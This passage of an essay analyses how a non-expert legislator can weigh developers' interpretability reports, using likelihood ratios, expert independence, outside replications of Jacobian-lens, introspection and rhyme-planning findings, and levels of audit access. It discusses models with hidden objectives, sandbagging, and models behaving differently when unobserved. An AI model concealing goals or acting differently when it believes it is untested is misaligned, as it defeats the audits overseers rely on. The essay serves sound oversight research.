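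The most worrying circumstances may be impossible to reproduce. Shen distinguishes between cases where people can sample the conditions they care about and cases where they have to infer what will happen from other evidence. An outside tester, at least, has to infer how a model behaves when it is certain that nobody is testing it. Vishwarupe and colleagues' protocol requires an auditor who cannot construct a convincing version of ordinary use to report that the gap is undetermined. Shen's claim that running the model is sufficient seems too strong for such cases. He does allow that interpretability can help when people cannot specify in advance exactly what they want from a model, and that it can require less data.

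For the legislator, the behavioural approach mainly changes who can testify. She no longer depends on the few people with white-box access, because journalists, academics and rival companies can all run the comparison on a public model, and she can try a simple version herself. This helps with claims about common behaviour, but less with claims about rare or deliberately hidden behaviour, because many witnesses may all have seen the same good conduct. Vishwarupe and colleagues think a complete audit should also include internal evidence when access permits.

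### Relying on reliable methods instead

People can also judge a method by its reliability instead of looking inside it, as they do with a thermometer. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) calls his version of this idea computational reliabilism, which he adapts partly from Goldman's own theory of justified belief. On this view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that its outputs are true most of the time. The person doesn't need to know how the algorithm reached that output.

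Durán describes three types of indicator that an algorithm is reliable:

- its technical performance, including its error rates and how well it does on new data
- its connection to established science, including the knowledge of the experts who build and use it
- its reception by scientific communities, through debate, testing and attempts to replicate its results

Durán's cautionary example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on over 1,850 identity photographs to classify people as criminals or non-criminals from their faces. Its AUC was 0.954, where random guessing gives 0.5. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original result was not just overfitting. Durán argues that however high the score, it doesn't justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal. Examining the network might show which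 facial measurements produced a label, but would not make those measurements evidence of crime. The network fails on his second type of indicator because it has no connection to research on what crime is or why people commit it.

(Durán may be too quick to dismiss inspection. He concedes in a footnote that a supporter could use it to show that the network ignored everything scientifically relevant, which would be a good reason not to believe its output.)

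The same reasoning applies to interpretability tools, since a probe with a high score may have learned some irrelevant difference between its two sets of prompts. A tool can also be reliable in one setting but not in another. Durán notes that Watson for Oncology, an IBM system for recommending cancer treatments, sold well in the United States, but only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of clinicians in South Korea and Denmark. A probe that works on one model may likewise fail on another. An algorithm that is right most of the time may still not be good enough if the few models it gets wrong are the dangerous ones.

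Computational reliabilism avoids testimony in one sense. Two legislators might read identical sentences in the system cards of two companies, when only the first company used a reliable method. By Durán's definition, only the first legislator is justified in believing what she read, even if neither knows anything about the methods. This may be a correct account of justification, but it is little help to either legislator before a vote, since neither can tell whether the company she read about used a reliable method.

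To find out, the legislator would have to rely on what others tell her about the indicators. She would learn about technical performance from test reports. The quality of the experts' contribution is harder to verify, because some of it is tacit or undocumented. Durán accepts that people cannot always access the indicators and does not settle how to weigh them when they conflict. His account gives her more places to look than a single company's explanation, and several of them correspond to things Goldman thought a novice could use. But Levy's objection still applies, because she needs to know whose account of the indicators to believe.

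His third type of indicator also depends on what outsiders can examine. One of Durán's examples is BenevolentAI, a system that helped researchers identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other doctors warned that the drug could weaken the body's defences against viruses, especially in patients with poor immunity, and the original researchers largely accepted the concern. The critics could make this argument because people other than the drug's proposers knew about its effects on the body. Critics of an interpretability finding about a closed model cannot draw on independent knowledge of the model's internals.

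## How much a report should change a reader's belief

Suppose a company writes in a system card that it looked for a hidden objective in its new model and found none. The legislator can't check this, but if she estimates three probabilities, she can work out roughly how much the claim should change her belief. Sensitivity, s, is the probability that the company's method finds a hidden objective when there is one. The false-alarm rate, f, is the probability that it reports one when there is none. The suppression probability, w, is the probability that the company leaves out an unfavourable finding and publishes the "found none" sentence anyway. The values below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for a model in ordinary use.

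### From a clean report to a likelihood ratio

Imagine 2,000 models, of which 1,800 have no hidden objective. A reader who knows nothing else should be 90% confident that a given model has none. Suppose the method finds the objective in 60% of models that have one (s = 0.6) and raises a false alarm about 5% of models that don't (f = 0.05). It then clears 1,710 of the 1,800 models without a hidden objective and raises a false alarm about 90. Of the 200 models with one, it finds the objective in 120 and misses it in 80.

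If companies publish every result, readers see 1,790 clean reports, of which 1,710 are true. A clean report raises the reader's confidence from 90% to about 95.5%. If companies suppress half of their unfavourable findings, 45 of the false alarms and 60 of the correct alarms also become clean reports. Then 1,755 of 1,895 clean reports are true, and the reader's confidence should rise only to about 92.6%.

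The same reasoning gives a general formula. When there is no hidden objective, a clean report comes about either because the method finds nothing (1 − f) or because it raises a false alarm that the company suppresses (fw). When there is one, either the method misses it (1 − s) or the method finds it and the company suppresses the finding (sw). The likelihood ratio compares the two totals:

LR = [(1 − f) + fw] / [(1 − s) + sw]

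The reader multiplies her prior odds by this ratio. Odds of 9 to 1 times 2.375 give about 21 to 1, or a probability of 95.5%. With w at 0.5, the ratio falls to 1.39, and with w at 1 it is 1, so the report should not change her belief. People who start from different priors can still agree on the ratio. With the ratio at 2.375, someone who thought a hidden objective as likely as not would move from 50% to about 70%.

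Even if a company reports everything it finds and its tests raise no false alarms, the tests' sensitivity, s, limits how much a clean report can change a reader's belief. The likelihood ratio is then 1/(1 − s). If s were 0.15, near the highest rate at which auditors using a verbalizer detected one planted motive, a clean report would raise the reader's belief from 90% to only 91%.

A team can suppress a result without writing anything false. It might run two analyses with different layers or thresholds and describe only the one that found nothing. If the two succeed or fail independently, at least one will find nothing in 64% of models with a hidden objective, and the reader should be 93.3% confident that the model has no hidden objective, instead of 95.5%. If the team runs five analyses and describes only one that found nothing, the reader should be 90.7% confident.

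A company could also say nothing about hidden objectives after a bad result. A published report that found none would then still count fully as evidence, and silence would suggest a bad result. But a reader can seldom draw that conclusion, because companies that never looked for hidden objectives also say nothing about them.

The legislator won't know w, but for a single report she can use her average estimate of it. If she thinks a company is equally likely to publish everything or to withhold every unfavourable finding, she should react as if w were 0.5. The difference between being unsure of w and knowing that it is 0.5 only matters once she has more than one report.

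### When a second opinion counts

Suppose a second analyst, with the same error rates and no suppression, examines the model and also finds nothing. If her errors are independent of the first analyst's once the truth is fixed, the reader multiplies the odds by 2.375 again and goes from 95.5% to about 98.1%. If she just repeats the first analyst's report, the reader should stay at 95.5%.

What separates these cases is Goldman's condition that the second expert must be more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Let H be the claim that there is no hidden objective, and let X(H) and Y(H) mean that analysts X and Y accept it. Y's agreement adds support only if:

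P(Y(H) | X(H) and H) > P(Y(H) | X(H) and not-H)

When a source repeats a company's finding, the reader should multiply her odds that the finding is true by the probability that the source would repeat it if it were true, divided by the probability that the source would repeat it if it were false. A newsletter that repeats 80% of the company's findings, whether or not they are true, gives 0.8/0.8, or 1, so its report should not change her odds even though it leaves some findings out. Goldman calls such a source a non-discriminating reflector.

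A critical reviewer's agreement can raise a reader's confidence even if she doesn't repeat the experiment. Suppose she would catch half of the misses in the company's analysis and would never object to a correct result. Her agreement then doubles the odds that the result is correct, raising the reader's confidence from 95.5% to 97.7%, nearly as much as a fresh analysis would. It is unclear whether a reviewer could catch that many misses by reading a system card.

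Two analysts can agree often without copying each other. Barnett points out in *Belief Dependence* that two people who are each right five times out of six must agree at least two-thirds of the time, even if they have never met. The reader needs to know whether the analysts agree more often than their accuracy explains, and in particular whether they make the same mistakes.

An analyst who has already read the company's report can still try to give a separate opinion. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, gives the example of a doctor who sets aside a colleague's diagnosis and reports only what the symptoms and test results suggest to her. She may believe, all things considered, that her colleague is right, but if she lets that belief influence her second opinion, the patient will count the first diagnosis twice. An interpretability analyst could also commit to a conclusion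 before learning what the company found.

### Coady's objection

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that an opinion can have some evidential value even if it depends wholly on someone else's, and that Goldman's proof to the contrary rests on an illegitimate assumption. According to Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, the proof's probabilities measure how confident the novice can reasonably be given her evidence, and Goldman assumes they stay fixed when she learns the follower's opinion. But the follower chose whom to follow, and that choice may be evidence that the person chosen is reliable. If several sensible people who know a weather forecaster's record rely on her, a stranger has more reason to believe her forecast, because they may be good judges of forecasters even if they forecast badly themselves.

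Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's *What to Believe Now*, finds this persuasive for climate science. Many scientists who accept that humans are warming the planet rely on a smaller number of colleagues, but they are well placed to recognise which colleagues are competent.

The objection also holds in the model. The legislator thinks it equally likely that the company publishes everything and that it withholds every unfavourable finding. A clean report has brought her confidence to 92.6%. A former employee, who knows the company's habits but hasn't examined the AI model, then endorses the report. If people like him endorse 80% of clean reports from candid companies and 20% of those from companies that withhold unfavourable findings, his endorsement should raise her confidence to about 94.3%.

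This example also satisfies Goldman's inequality. From the legislator's point of view, a true clean report is more likely than a false one to come from a candid company, and the former employee is more likely to endorse candid companies. His agreement can therefore add support for the claim even though he didn't check it.

However many such endorsers there are, though, they can at most convince the legislator that the company is candid, which would leave her belief at 95.5%. They can't tell her whether the company's method missed something in this model. A single analyst who makes her own measurement can take the legislator past 95.5%.

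Barnett separates the follower's judgment of a source from his agreement with it. Suppose a student checks that his neighbour is good at logic before copying her exam answers. His approval of her is some evidence that her answers are right. But if an onlooker already knows that he approved of her, his copied answers provide no further evidence, and his approval would be equally strong evidence if he had fallen ill and missed the exam. Likewise, the legislator should count the former employee's good opinion of the company only once, however many of its reports he endorses.

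Coady's argument also needs followers who can tell good sources from bad ones. Huang's *Track Records* simulates scientists who estimate a coin's bias from their own tosses and have complete, accurate records of one another's past predictions. When they also took advice from the colleagues with the best records, they became less accurate overall, and the scientists consulted most were less likely to be the most accurate. The community had settled too early on the opinions of a few people. A coin-tossing model can't show how often this happens in interpretability, but it shows that a group can choose its authorities badly even when nobody copies blindly.

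News coverage is an even weaker case. Alexandra rejects Coady's further claim that a rumour generally becomes more credible as it spreads, because people may pass on whatever fits their existing beliefs. He grants that workplace rumours are often accurate, since those who hear them have a stake in the truth and some have relevant information. But few people who pass on a company's finding about a closed model have information that could contradict it.

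### Shared tools, training and funding

Analysts who have no contact with each other can still reach conclusions that aren't independent. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge a chicken's sex by its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that they never misapply. They all say that a particular chicken is male. One person, who uses an equally reliable method based on head movements, says it is female. Barnett concludes that an onlooker should consider male and female equally likely, because everyone who uses the strut method was bound to give the same answer.

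Interpretability tools allow for more variation than that, but analysts who use the same tool may still miss the same things. Suppose a tool finds every hidden objective of one sort and only 20% of another, and the two sorts are equally common. Its average sensitivity is 0.6, as before. If one analyst has used the tool and found nothing, any hidden objective must be of the second sort, and another analyst using the same tool would miss it 80% of the time. Her clean report raises the reader's confidence that there is no hidden objective from 95.5% to 96.2%, whereas a report from an analyst whose misses are independent would raise it to 98.1%. The second report loses most of its value even though both analysts worked competently and neither copied the other.

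Shared training can have the same effect if it teaches people to look in the same places. Wright (2024) says in *The Value of Independence between Experts* that ten identical experts who decide separately are like one person checking the same evidence ten times. Wright values experts with different skills and background knowledge because they can challenge a hypothesis from more directions. By that standard, a second team that specialises in steering or in training data may add more than another team that trains probes, even if the probing team is slightly better.

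Wright also shows that dependence isn't always harmful. Dellsén offers a proof that agreement among more autonomous experts is a better guide to truth, other things being equal. The proof assumes that the more and less autonomous groups are equally likely to agree on a hypothesis when it is true. Wright replies that the result reverses if one instead assumes they are equally likely to agree when it is false. Two experts who talk can also rule out possibilities that neither could alone. Two isolated analysts with sensitivities of 0.6 would together miss 16% of hidden objectives. A pair who pooled their leads and always published the same conclusion would be more useful to a reader if they missed less than 16% and raised no more false alarms than one analyst working alone.

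Shared funding matters mainly because the funder can suppress reports. Suppose two analysts make independent measurements, but the same company pays both and can veto their reports. The legislator again thinks the company is equally likely to veto nothing or to veto every unfavourable report. The first clean report raises her confidence to 92.6% and the second to only 93.7%, because a company that would suppress one unfavourable report would also suppress the other. If the second analyst's contract let her publish freely, her clean report would raise the legislator's confidence to 96.8%.

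### When the report is bad news

Now suppose the company reports that it found a hidden objective or deception. In the original 2,000 models, 120 such alarms are correct and 90 are false, so a published alarm raises the probability of a hidden objective from 10% to about 57%. If the company suppresses half of its alarms, 60 correct ones and 45 false ones remain, and the probability is still 57%. The ratio in favour of presence is s(1 − w) / f(1 − w), and the suppression terms cancel. A reader who suspects a company of suppressing bad news should therefore discount its clean reports, but that suspicion is no reason to discount its alarms. The exception is a company that is more likely to suppress true alarms than false ones, because the alarms it does publish are then weaker evidence.

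The false-alarm rate, f, affects confidence in an alarm far more than confidence in a clean report. If f drops from 5% to 1%, the probability after an alarm rises from 57% to 87%, while confidence after a clean report rises only from 95.5% to 95.7%. This is a problem because researchers have measured false alarms less often than misses, and the skilled team in the sandbagging game accused all three innocent models.

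One alarm can also outweigh more than one clean report. With the original error rates, an alarm multiplies the odds of a hidden objective by 12, and each independent clean report divides them by 2.375, so it takes three clean reports to cancel one alarm. If two analysts gave clean reports and a third raised an alarm, a legislator who went with the majority would be wrongly reassured, because the three reports together still raise the odds.

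An alarm is weaker evidence when the reporter gains from raising it. Suppose a firm that sells interpretability tools reports a hidden objective after one in five of the searches that find nothing. Among the 2,000 models, it would then report 136 true alarms and 432 false ones, so an alarm from this firm would raise the probability of a hidden objective to only 24%. A developer that wants to sell the model has no such reason to invent a problem, so its alarm would still raise the probability to 57%. Reports against the reporter's interest therefore deserve extra weight, but no more than the method's error rates allow.

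An unwelcome finding may have had more scrutiny than a welcome one. If a company repeats every analysis that raises an alarm, and publishes the alarm only when an independent second run confirms it, the reader should be about 94% confident that a published alarm is correct. But this practice makes the company's clean reports weaker evidence. If the company reports an unconfirmed alarm as a clean result, the reader should be 93.3% confident that a clean report is correct, the same as if the company had run two analyses and published the more favorable one. The staff may regard repeating alarms as ordinary caution, which is accurate for the alarms but not for the clean reports. A reader can ask whether the company also repeats analyses that find nothing.

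Publishing bad news can also make a company's later reassurances more credible. The legislator who gave even odds that the company hides every unfavourable result can rule that out once it publishes one, and its next clean report should bring her belief to 95.5% instead of 92.6%. A real company, though, might admit to mild problems and hide serious ones, so Anthropic's 29% figure is only weak evidence of what the company would do with a finding that could stop a release.

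### Which quantities access could change

Open weights could mainly change conditional independence, because people with different tools, training and employers could examine the same model. The developer would also no longer control w for those people's reports, though researchers may still leave their own dull or awkward results unpublished. Structured access could raise s for outsiders who would otherwise see only text, within the limits of the permitted operations, and make their errors less dependent on the developer's. A third-party audit could lower w if the auditor controls what it publishes, and raise s if the auditor sees enough of the model. Under any of these three arrangements, outsiders could reduce uncertainty about s and f by trying the developer's method on models whose properties they already know.

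## What open weights add to a report

Specialists who download a model's weights could rerun the analysis in the developer's report or run one the report left out. How much this helps the legislator depends on whether any specialists do this and whether the open model is the one she is worried about.

### What an outsider needs

Weights alone are not enough to rerun a finding. An outsider also needs the exact prompts, including their formatting, and settings such as the layer, token and steering strength. If the original team used a trained probe, sparse autoencoder or verbalizer, the outsider needs a copy, or enough data and computing power to train another. If a language model graded the results, the outsider also needs the grader's instructions. Rerunning the 29% figure on Mythos Preview would also require the filtered transcripts.

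Developers who report findings about closed models typically publish a description of the method, some example prompts and sometimes code that works on open models. They keep the weights private, and usually also the instruments they trained on those weights. Smaller omissions matter too. When Jacopin tested a 2025 Anthropic finding in *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), he had to choose the steering strength himself because the original study didn't include a value. The best value in his experiments ranged from 1 to 25, depending on the model and tool.

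A lack of materials may hinder reproduction more than a lack of skill. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), an AI agent reproduced 77.4% of 2,190 claims from 20 data-analysis papers. About 60% of the failures came from problems with the data, 11% from analyses that the papers had not specified well enough, and another 11% from the agent's own errors. The papers were not interpretability research, but a missing autoencoder would presumably cause similar problems to a missing dataset.

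Computing costs vary. Jacopin used one consumer graphics card. An independent researcher testing Llama 3.1 405B had to rent eight high-end chips and could afford to run only a compressed version of the weights.

Some questions can't be answered from the finished weights. Šekrst wanted to know where models' statements about their own consciousness come from, so she followed the Pythia and OLMo 2 model families through 66 saved stages of early training and searched the training texts. The standard denial of consciousness was almost absent from the large general text collections but common in the small sets of example dialogues used later in training. She could do this only because the developers had published the intermediate versions and the texts.

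### Public tools in 2026

The tool non-experts are most likely to encounter is Neuronpedia, a website run by Decode Research where visitors can browse autoencoder components, steer open models and trace circuits without installing anything. On one page, a component of Llama 3 8B is labeled "phrases that discuss replication issues and concerns in scientific research". GPT-4o mini wrote that label, and checking its accuracy requires an experiment.

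Other tools are mainly for researchers. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope is a collection of sparse autoencoders already trained on its open Gemma models, so outsiders don't have to pay to train their own. The open-source program circuit-tracer, maintained by Michael Hanna, maps which components influenced an output. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American academic service, lets researchers who lack the hardware run experiments on the internals of large open models.

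Volunteers add to this stock. Neuronpedia offers ready-made Jacobian lenses, a new kind of instrument, and asks the public to contribute more. Its lenses cover 36 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The collection *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* includes one for a model with 122 billion parameters, and *jspace lenses* includes raw evaluation records along with the instruments. Anyone with the skill can test these tools, which matters because the people who build them have an interest in making them look revealing.

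Access to a tool doesn't bring the ability to interpret it. In the comments on *A global workspace in language models*, a LessWrong forum post, one reader described a lens's word lists for layers 18 to 63 as a train of thought, from incredulity to denial. Another commenter warned that the "J-space" under discussion is not a vector space.

### The Jacobian lens on other models

That discussion concerned a finding from July 2026. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, claim that a small part of Claude's activations serves as a working memory for concepts that the model could put into words. They located it with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which measures how a small change to the activations h at one layer would change those at the last layer, averaged over many prompts:

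J = average of ∂h(last layer) / ∂h(this layer)

Multiplying an activation by this matrix, and then by the weights that turn last-layer activations into token scores, gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to say. Visitors to Neuronpedia can ask Qwen, an open model, how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Qwen answers correctly without writing out any reasoning, and the lens ranks "spiders" first.

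Anthropic released code for the core methods and invited outside experts to comment. One was Neel Nanda, whose replication with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Working from an advance draft, they fitted a lens to Qwen 3.6 27B using 25 prompts instead of the original team's 1,000.

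| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping a concept that the model is about to report | Weak but positive effect |
| Telling the model to think about something during another task | Moderate success |
| Sorting layers into bands by the similarity of their contents | Similar bands, but less clean |
| Concepts across languages, and misspelled words | Replicated |
| Word associations | Poor scores, which Nanda still counts as a success |
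| Recalling a fact in two steps | Weak effect, with a problem described below |
| Planning a rhyme, and arithmetic in several steps | Failed |

Nanda concludes that the core claims replicated. He defends the association result by noting that his test accepted only one answer per question, and he suspects that his own errors or a weaker model caused the two failures. These explanations are reasonable, but they leave few results that could have counted against the original claims.

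Calling the two-step recall result "replicated" leaves out a difference between Claude and Qwen. Suppose a model has to name the capital of the country that makes champagne. If it first works out "France" and then "Paris", replacing "France" with another country partway through should change the answer. But the answer might also change because the directions for France and Paris overlap, so that altering one alters the other. Nanda rejected this explanation for Claude because swapping the intermediate step worked better than swapping the answer. In Qwen, swapping the answer worked better. He thinks his questions were too easy, which may be right, but his experiment doesn't rule out the simpler explanation for Qwen.

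A second team had broader success. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, ran eleven families of intervention experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B and on two models that pass activations through the same layers repeatedly. They report a working memory in all three, although the conditions under which they could read and alter it differed between models. Some results also depended on the method. Two disappeared with a more careful readout, and one apparent failure disappeared when they removed ten directions instead of one.

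*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* is a post by someone who says they are neither an AI researcher nor a developer, and who used AI to help write all the code. It compares the J-lens with the logit lens, an older method that does not use the averaged matrix. On GPT-2 small, the J-lens was worse at recovering the model's next token at all 11 layers. On GPT-2 medium, it was better at one layer out of 23, with a rank of 220 against 221 at best. More data and different settings did not change the overall result.

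The author checked the software sensibly, and the result may well be correct. But it has little bearing on the original claim, because the test used GPT-2, a tiny model from 2019, and measured how well the lens predicts text. The claim was about concepts a model uses in its reasoning without writing them down. A legislator searching for replications would find this post, with "failed replication" in its title, and would have trouble working out why it should count for less than Nanda's.

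Critics and supporters may also describe similar evidence differently. According to AXR Lab's *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel found no clear three-part layer structure when Anthropic's code was run on open models, and he treats this as a refutation. Nanda saw four or five overlapping bands in Qwen and listed the analysis among his replications.

### Introspection on three open models

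In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models can notice changes to their own activations. He added a direction for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. To succeed, the model had to say yes and name the concept before its own words could reveal it, and remain coherent. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms.

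Outsiders who tried this on open models got very different answers:

- Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, followed Anthropic's procedure on Llama 3.1 8B, and the model named the injected concept 20% of the time.
- The author of *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* got no successes in 400 trials. Weak injections left the concept unmentioned, and strong ones made the model name it in the middle of gibberish.
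- In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Qwen 32B normally denied that anything had happened, but the probabilities it gave to possible answers showed some sensitivity to the injection.

Bad luck alone is unlikely to explain the 405B result. The author ran 20 trials for each combination of concept, strength and prompt. If any combination had worked as often as it did for Opus, the chance of 20 straight failures for that combination would have been about 1%. But the author tried only two concepts and used compressed weights, which could have disturbed the effect.

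The author suspects that Anthropic's particular training produced the ability. Hahami and colleagues' result is hard to square with that, since Llama 3.1 8B is a much smaller model from Meta. Perhaps the two studies judged success differently. The Qwen study used a softer measure again, and one known worry about it is that steering might make a model more inclined to say "yes" to anything. (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) notes that the researcher who raised this worry also found above-chance detection in a task without yes-or-no answers.)

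Someone could truthfully tell the legislator either that outsiders have replicated the introspection finding or that they tried and failed, so she would have to ask what the model had to do to count as introspecting.

### Rhyme planning

In 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before it writes the line. When the model was given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," its components for "rabbit" were active at the line break. Suppressing those components and injecting another word changed the completion only when the researchers did it at the line break. Across 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million components.

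Jacopin tried to reproduce this on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. As in Claude, his intervention worked at only one place in the prompt. But that place was next to the rhyme word, where an injection can directly make the model output the word. Intervening at the line break had no effect on the rhyme.

His prompts ended just before the rhyme, when the models may have had nothing left to plan, so he had them write the whole line. In Gemma 2 2B, injecting a word at the line break made it the first word of the line in 703 of 720 attempts, but the model showed no sign of composing the line towards it as a rhyme. He then stopped using the transcoder and replaced Gemma's entire activation at the line break with one from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that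 could easily be chance.

Jacopin calls the planning claim "not recovered" rather than refuted. Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably hundreds of times larger than his models, and he could not select components by Anthropic's method because the necessary software did not exist for his transcoders. He also cites work by Hanna and Ameisen that found rhyme planning in Qwen models, more strongly in the larger ones.

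His results show how much the tools can matter. The size of the steering effect varied more than a millionfold across his set-ups, and it varied more with the transcoder than with the model. He also found that one of his earlier analyses had reported rhyme components as active because it read activations from the wrong point in the network. At the correct point, their activations were exactly zero. One of his earlier papers had described a similar experiment as a replication of Anthropic's, although the effect occurred at a different place.

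### Findings that someone could check and findings that someone has checked

In all three cases the outsiders worked on different models from the original team, so none of them checked the finding about Claude. Nanda's team made a new finding about Qwen, which anyone with the skill and a few powerful chips can try to check by downloading the same model. When Qwen read ambiguous sentences, the lens picked up Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean". When the researchers steered against these tokens, the model more often missed a pun about a boiled egg being "hard to beat". Nanda calls the results preliminary and has not ruled out other explanations.

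Such a finding gives the legislator a little reassurance even if nobody has tried to check it. Publishing an invented number is risky when a stranger can rerun the measurement. Hiding an unfavourable result is less risky, because the stranger has to think of the analysis that the company left out. Suppose the prospect of outside scrutiny cuts the probability that a company suppresses an unfavourable result from 0.5 to 0.25. With the error rates used earlier, a clean report should then leave her 94.0% confident that the model has no hidden objective, compared with 92.6% at the higher probability.

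A non-expert gains much more from knowing that an outsider examined the model than from knowing only that one might have. Suppose a candid company's clean report has made her 95.5% confident that the model has no hidden objective. A competent outsider who examined the model would have a 60% chance of finding a hidden objective that the company missed, would publish it, and would never raise a false alarm. If there is a 25% chance that such a person has examined the model, the absence of any objection should raise her confidence to only 96.2%. If she knows that the person examined it and found nothing, she should be 98.2% confident.

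Using an instrument in a new study does not by itself test it, although wide use can make it look tested. For example, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses the J-lens to describe what certain directions dispose a model to say.

AI agents may make checking easier. Nanda found that a coding agent with the paper could build a J-lens fairly well, though he recommends checking its work. In *RECLAIM* (2026), agents tried to reproduce claims from machine-learning papers, and only 72 of 400 runs counted as reproductions. In some of the others, the agent repeated a number that came with the original files. A reader who saw only the final answer might have mistaken it for independent confirmation.

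### From an open model to a closed one

The legislator is probably more worried about the closed models that companies sell than about Qwen, but a result on Qwen can still be evidence about those models. Suppose she thinks the J-lens has an 80% chance of working on Qwen if it works on Claude, and a 30% chance if Anthropic is mistaken that it does. A successful replication would then multiply her odds that Anthropic is right by about 2.7, and a failure would divide them by 3.5.

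Replication on an open-weights model can test general claims, such as that language models have a working memory or that a certain instrument can read it, but not claims about one model's particular character. Whether Claude has a hidden objective depends on how Anthropic trained it, so finding none in Qwen is no evidence either way. Replication on another model also can't confirm a specific figure, because Nanda's results on Qwen would have been the same even if Anthropic had invented the numbers in its paper.

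A tool fitted to one model may not work on another, even a closely related one. The *Jacobian Lens Playground*, a public website, hides lenses fitted to a base model (the version before chat training) because they would give invalid readings on the chat version. Šekrst points out that her own sceptical work, like the field's positive claims, extrapolates from small models to large ones.

A company could reduce what readers must take on trust by running its analysis on an open model as well as its own and publishing both sets of results with the code. Outsiders could then rerun the analysis of the open model. If they got the same figures, the legislator would have some evidence that the team is competent and reports honestly, but still no direct check on the results from the company's own model.

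### The security objection

Companies have a safety reason, besides secrecy, for keeping weights closed. A developer that publishes weights can't take them back, and anyone who downloads them can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. If a model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, this may be a good argument against release, however useful the weights would be to researchers.

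Supporters of open release reply that the added danger depends on what people can already do with other open models, and that defenders can study the weights too. This reply is strong for a small or older model but weaker for one well ahead of everything already available. But checking a finding takes only a few competent people with sufficient access, so the security objection to publishing weights does not apply to letting a few outsiders examine the model.

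## What structured access adds to a report

Under structured access, an outsider sends requests to the developer's servers, such as "run this prompt and return the activations at layer 20" or "run it again with this direction subtracted". What she can tell the legislator depends on which requests the servers accept and whether they run the same model the developer sells.

Suppose a candid company's clean report has left a legislator 95.5% confident that a model has no hidden objective. An outside tester who sees only outputs might catch 20% of the hidden objectives that the company missed. If she raises false alarms 5% of the time, a clean report from her would raise the legislator's confidence to 96.2%. If access to the model's internals increased her catch rate to 60%, a clean report would raise it to 98.1%. Both catch rates are illustrative.

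### What each level of access lets an outsider test

Much of the current debate starts from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which describes two kinds of access between black-box and white-box. With grey-box access, an auditor sees some internal numbers, such as token probabilities. With "de facto white-box" access, she can run any analysis on the developer's servers but cannot copy the weights. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, which means access to information about the model, such as its training data and the results of internal tests.

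Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access into three levels, AL1 to AL3. Neither scheme is specifically about interpretability, but both can be matched to the claims that interpretability reports make:

| Access | Claims an outsider could test | 2024 category | 2026 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The model behaves as a finding predicts | Black-box | AL1 |
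| Raw chain of thought (the model's unedited written reasoning) | The model mentions being tested as often as the developer reports | Not listed | AL1 |
| Fine-tuning | The model has no concealed ability that retraining would bring out | De facto white-box | AL2 |
| Activations and gradients | A concept can be decoded, and other instruments agree with the developer's | De facto white-box | AL3 |
| Steering | The model uses the concept, because changing it alters behaviour more than a control does | De facto white-box | AL3 |
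| A copy of the weights | All of these, plus claims that need an analysis the developer's server does not offer | White-box | Not listed |

Casper and colleagues put fine-tuning beyond grey-box access, while Charnock and colleagues place it in the middle level of their scheme, partly because companies had already offered it. Charnock and colleagues treat information and time as separate dimensions, since an evaluator with only a week may not be able to use everything she receives. They count access to raw chain of thought as black-box because the evaluator still only sends inputs and reads text.

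For interpretability, the important boundary is between AL2 and AL3. Charnock and colleagues' general description of grey-box access includes reading some activations, but their list for AL2 leaves activations out. They also equate AL2 with the current "state of the art". A company could therefore truthfully say it gave outsiders state-of-the-art access even if none of them could run a probe.

Combining levels of access can be more useful than moving up one level. An outsider who can both fine-tune the model and read its activations could train a hidden behavior into a copy and test whether the developer's probe detects it.

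Casper and colleagues argue that testers who see only outputs can find failures but can't rule them out, because they can try only a tiny share of possible inputs. Their example is an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. With access to the model's activations, she could train a classifier on them to tell whether a user had said he was conservative or liberal. If no classifier could do this, she would have stronger evidence against pandering than any number of conversations could provide. But that result will be rare, since a capable model normally encodes what a user has just told it, whether or not it panders. A classifier may also fail because of its own flaws, even though the model does encode the user's politics.

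Developers can also grant access to only part of a model. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) suggest that layer-by-layer access is enough for sparse autoencoders and steering vectors, while tracing a computation across layers needs more. If a developer opened only the layer it used in its own analysis, an outsider could check the published readings but not whether another layer would have given a different answer, as one did in the experiment on a model with an implanted motive.

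### Outputs as the minimum

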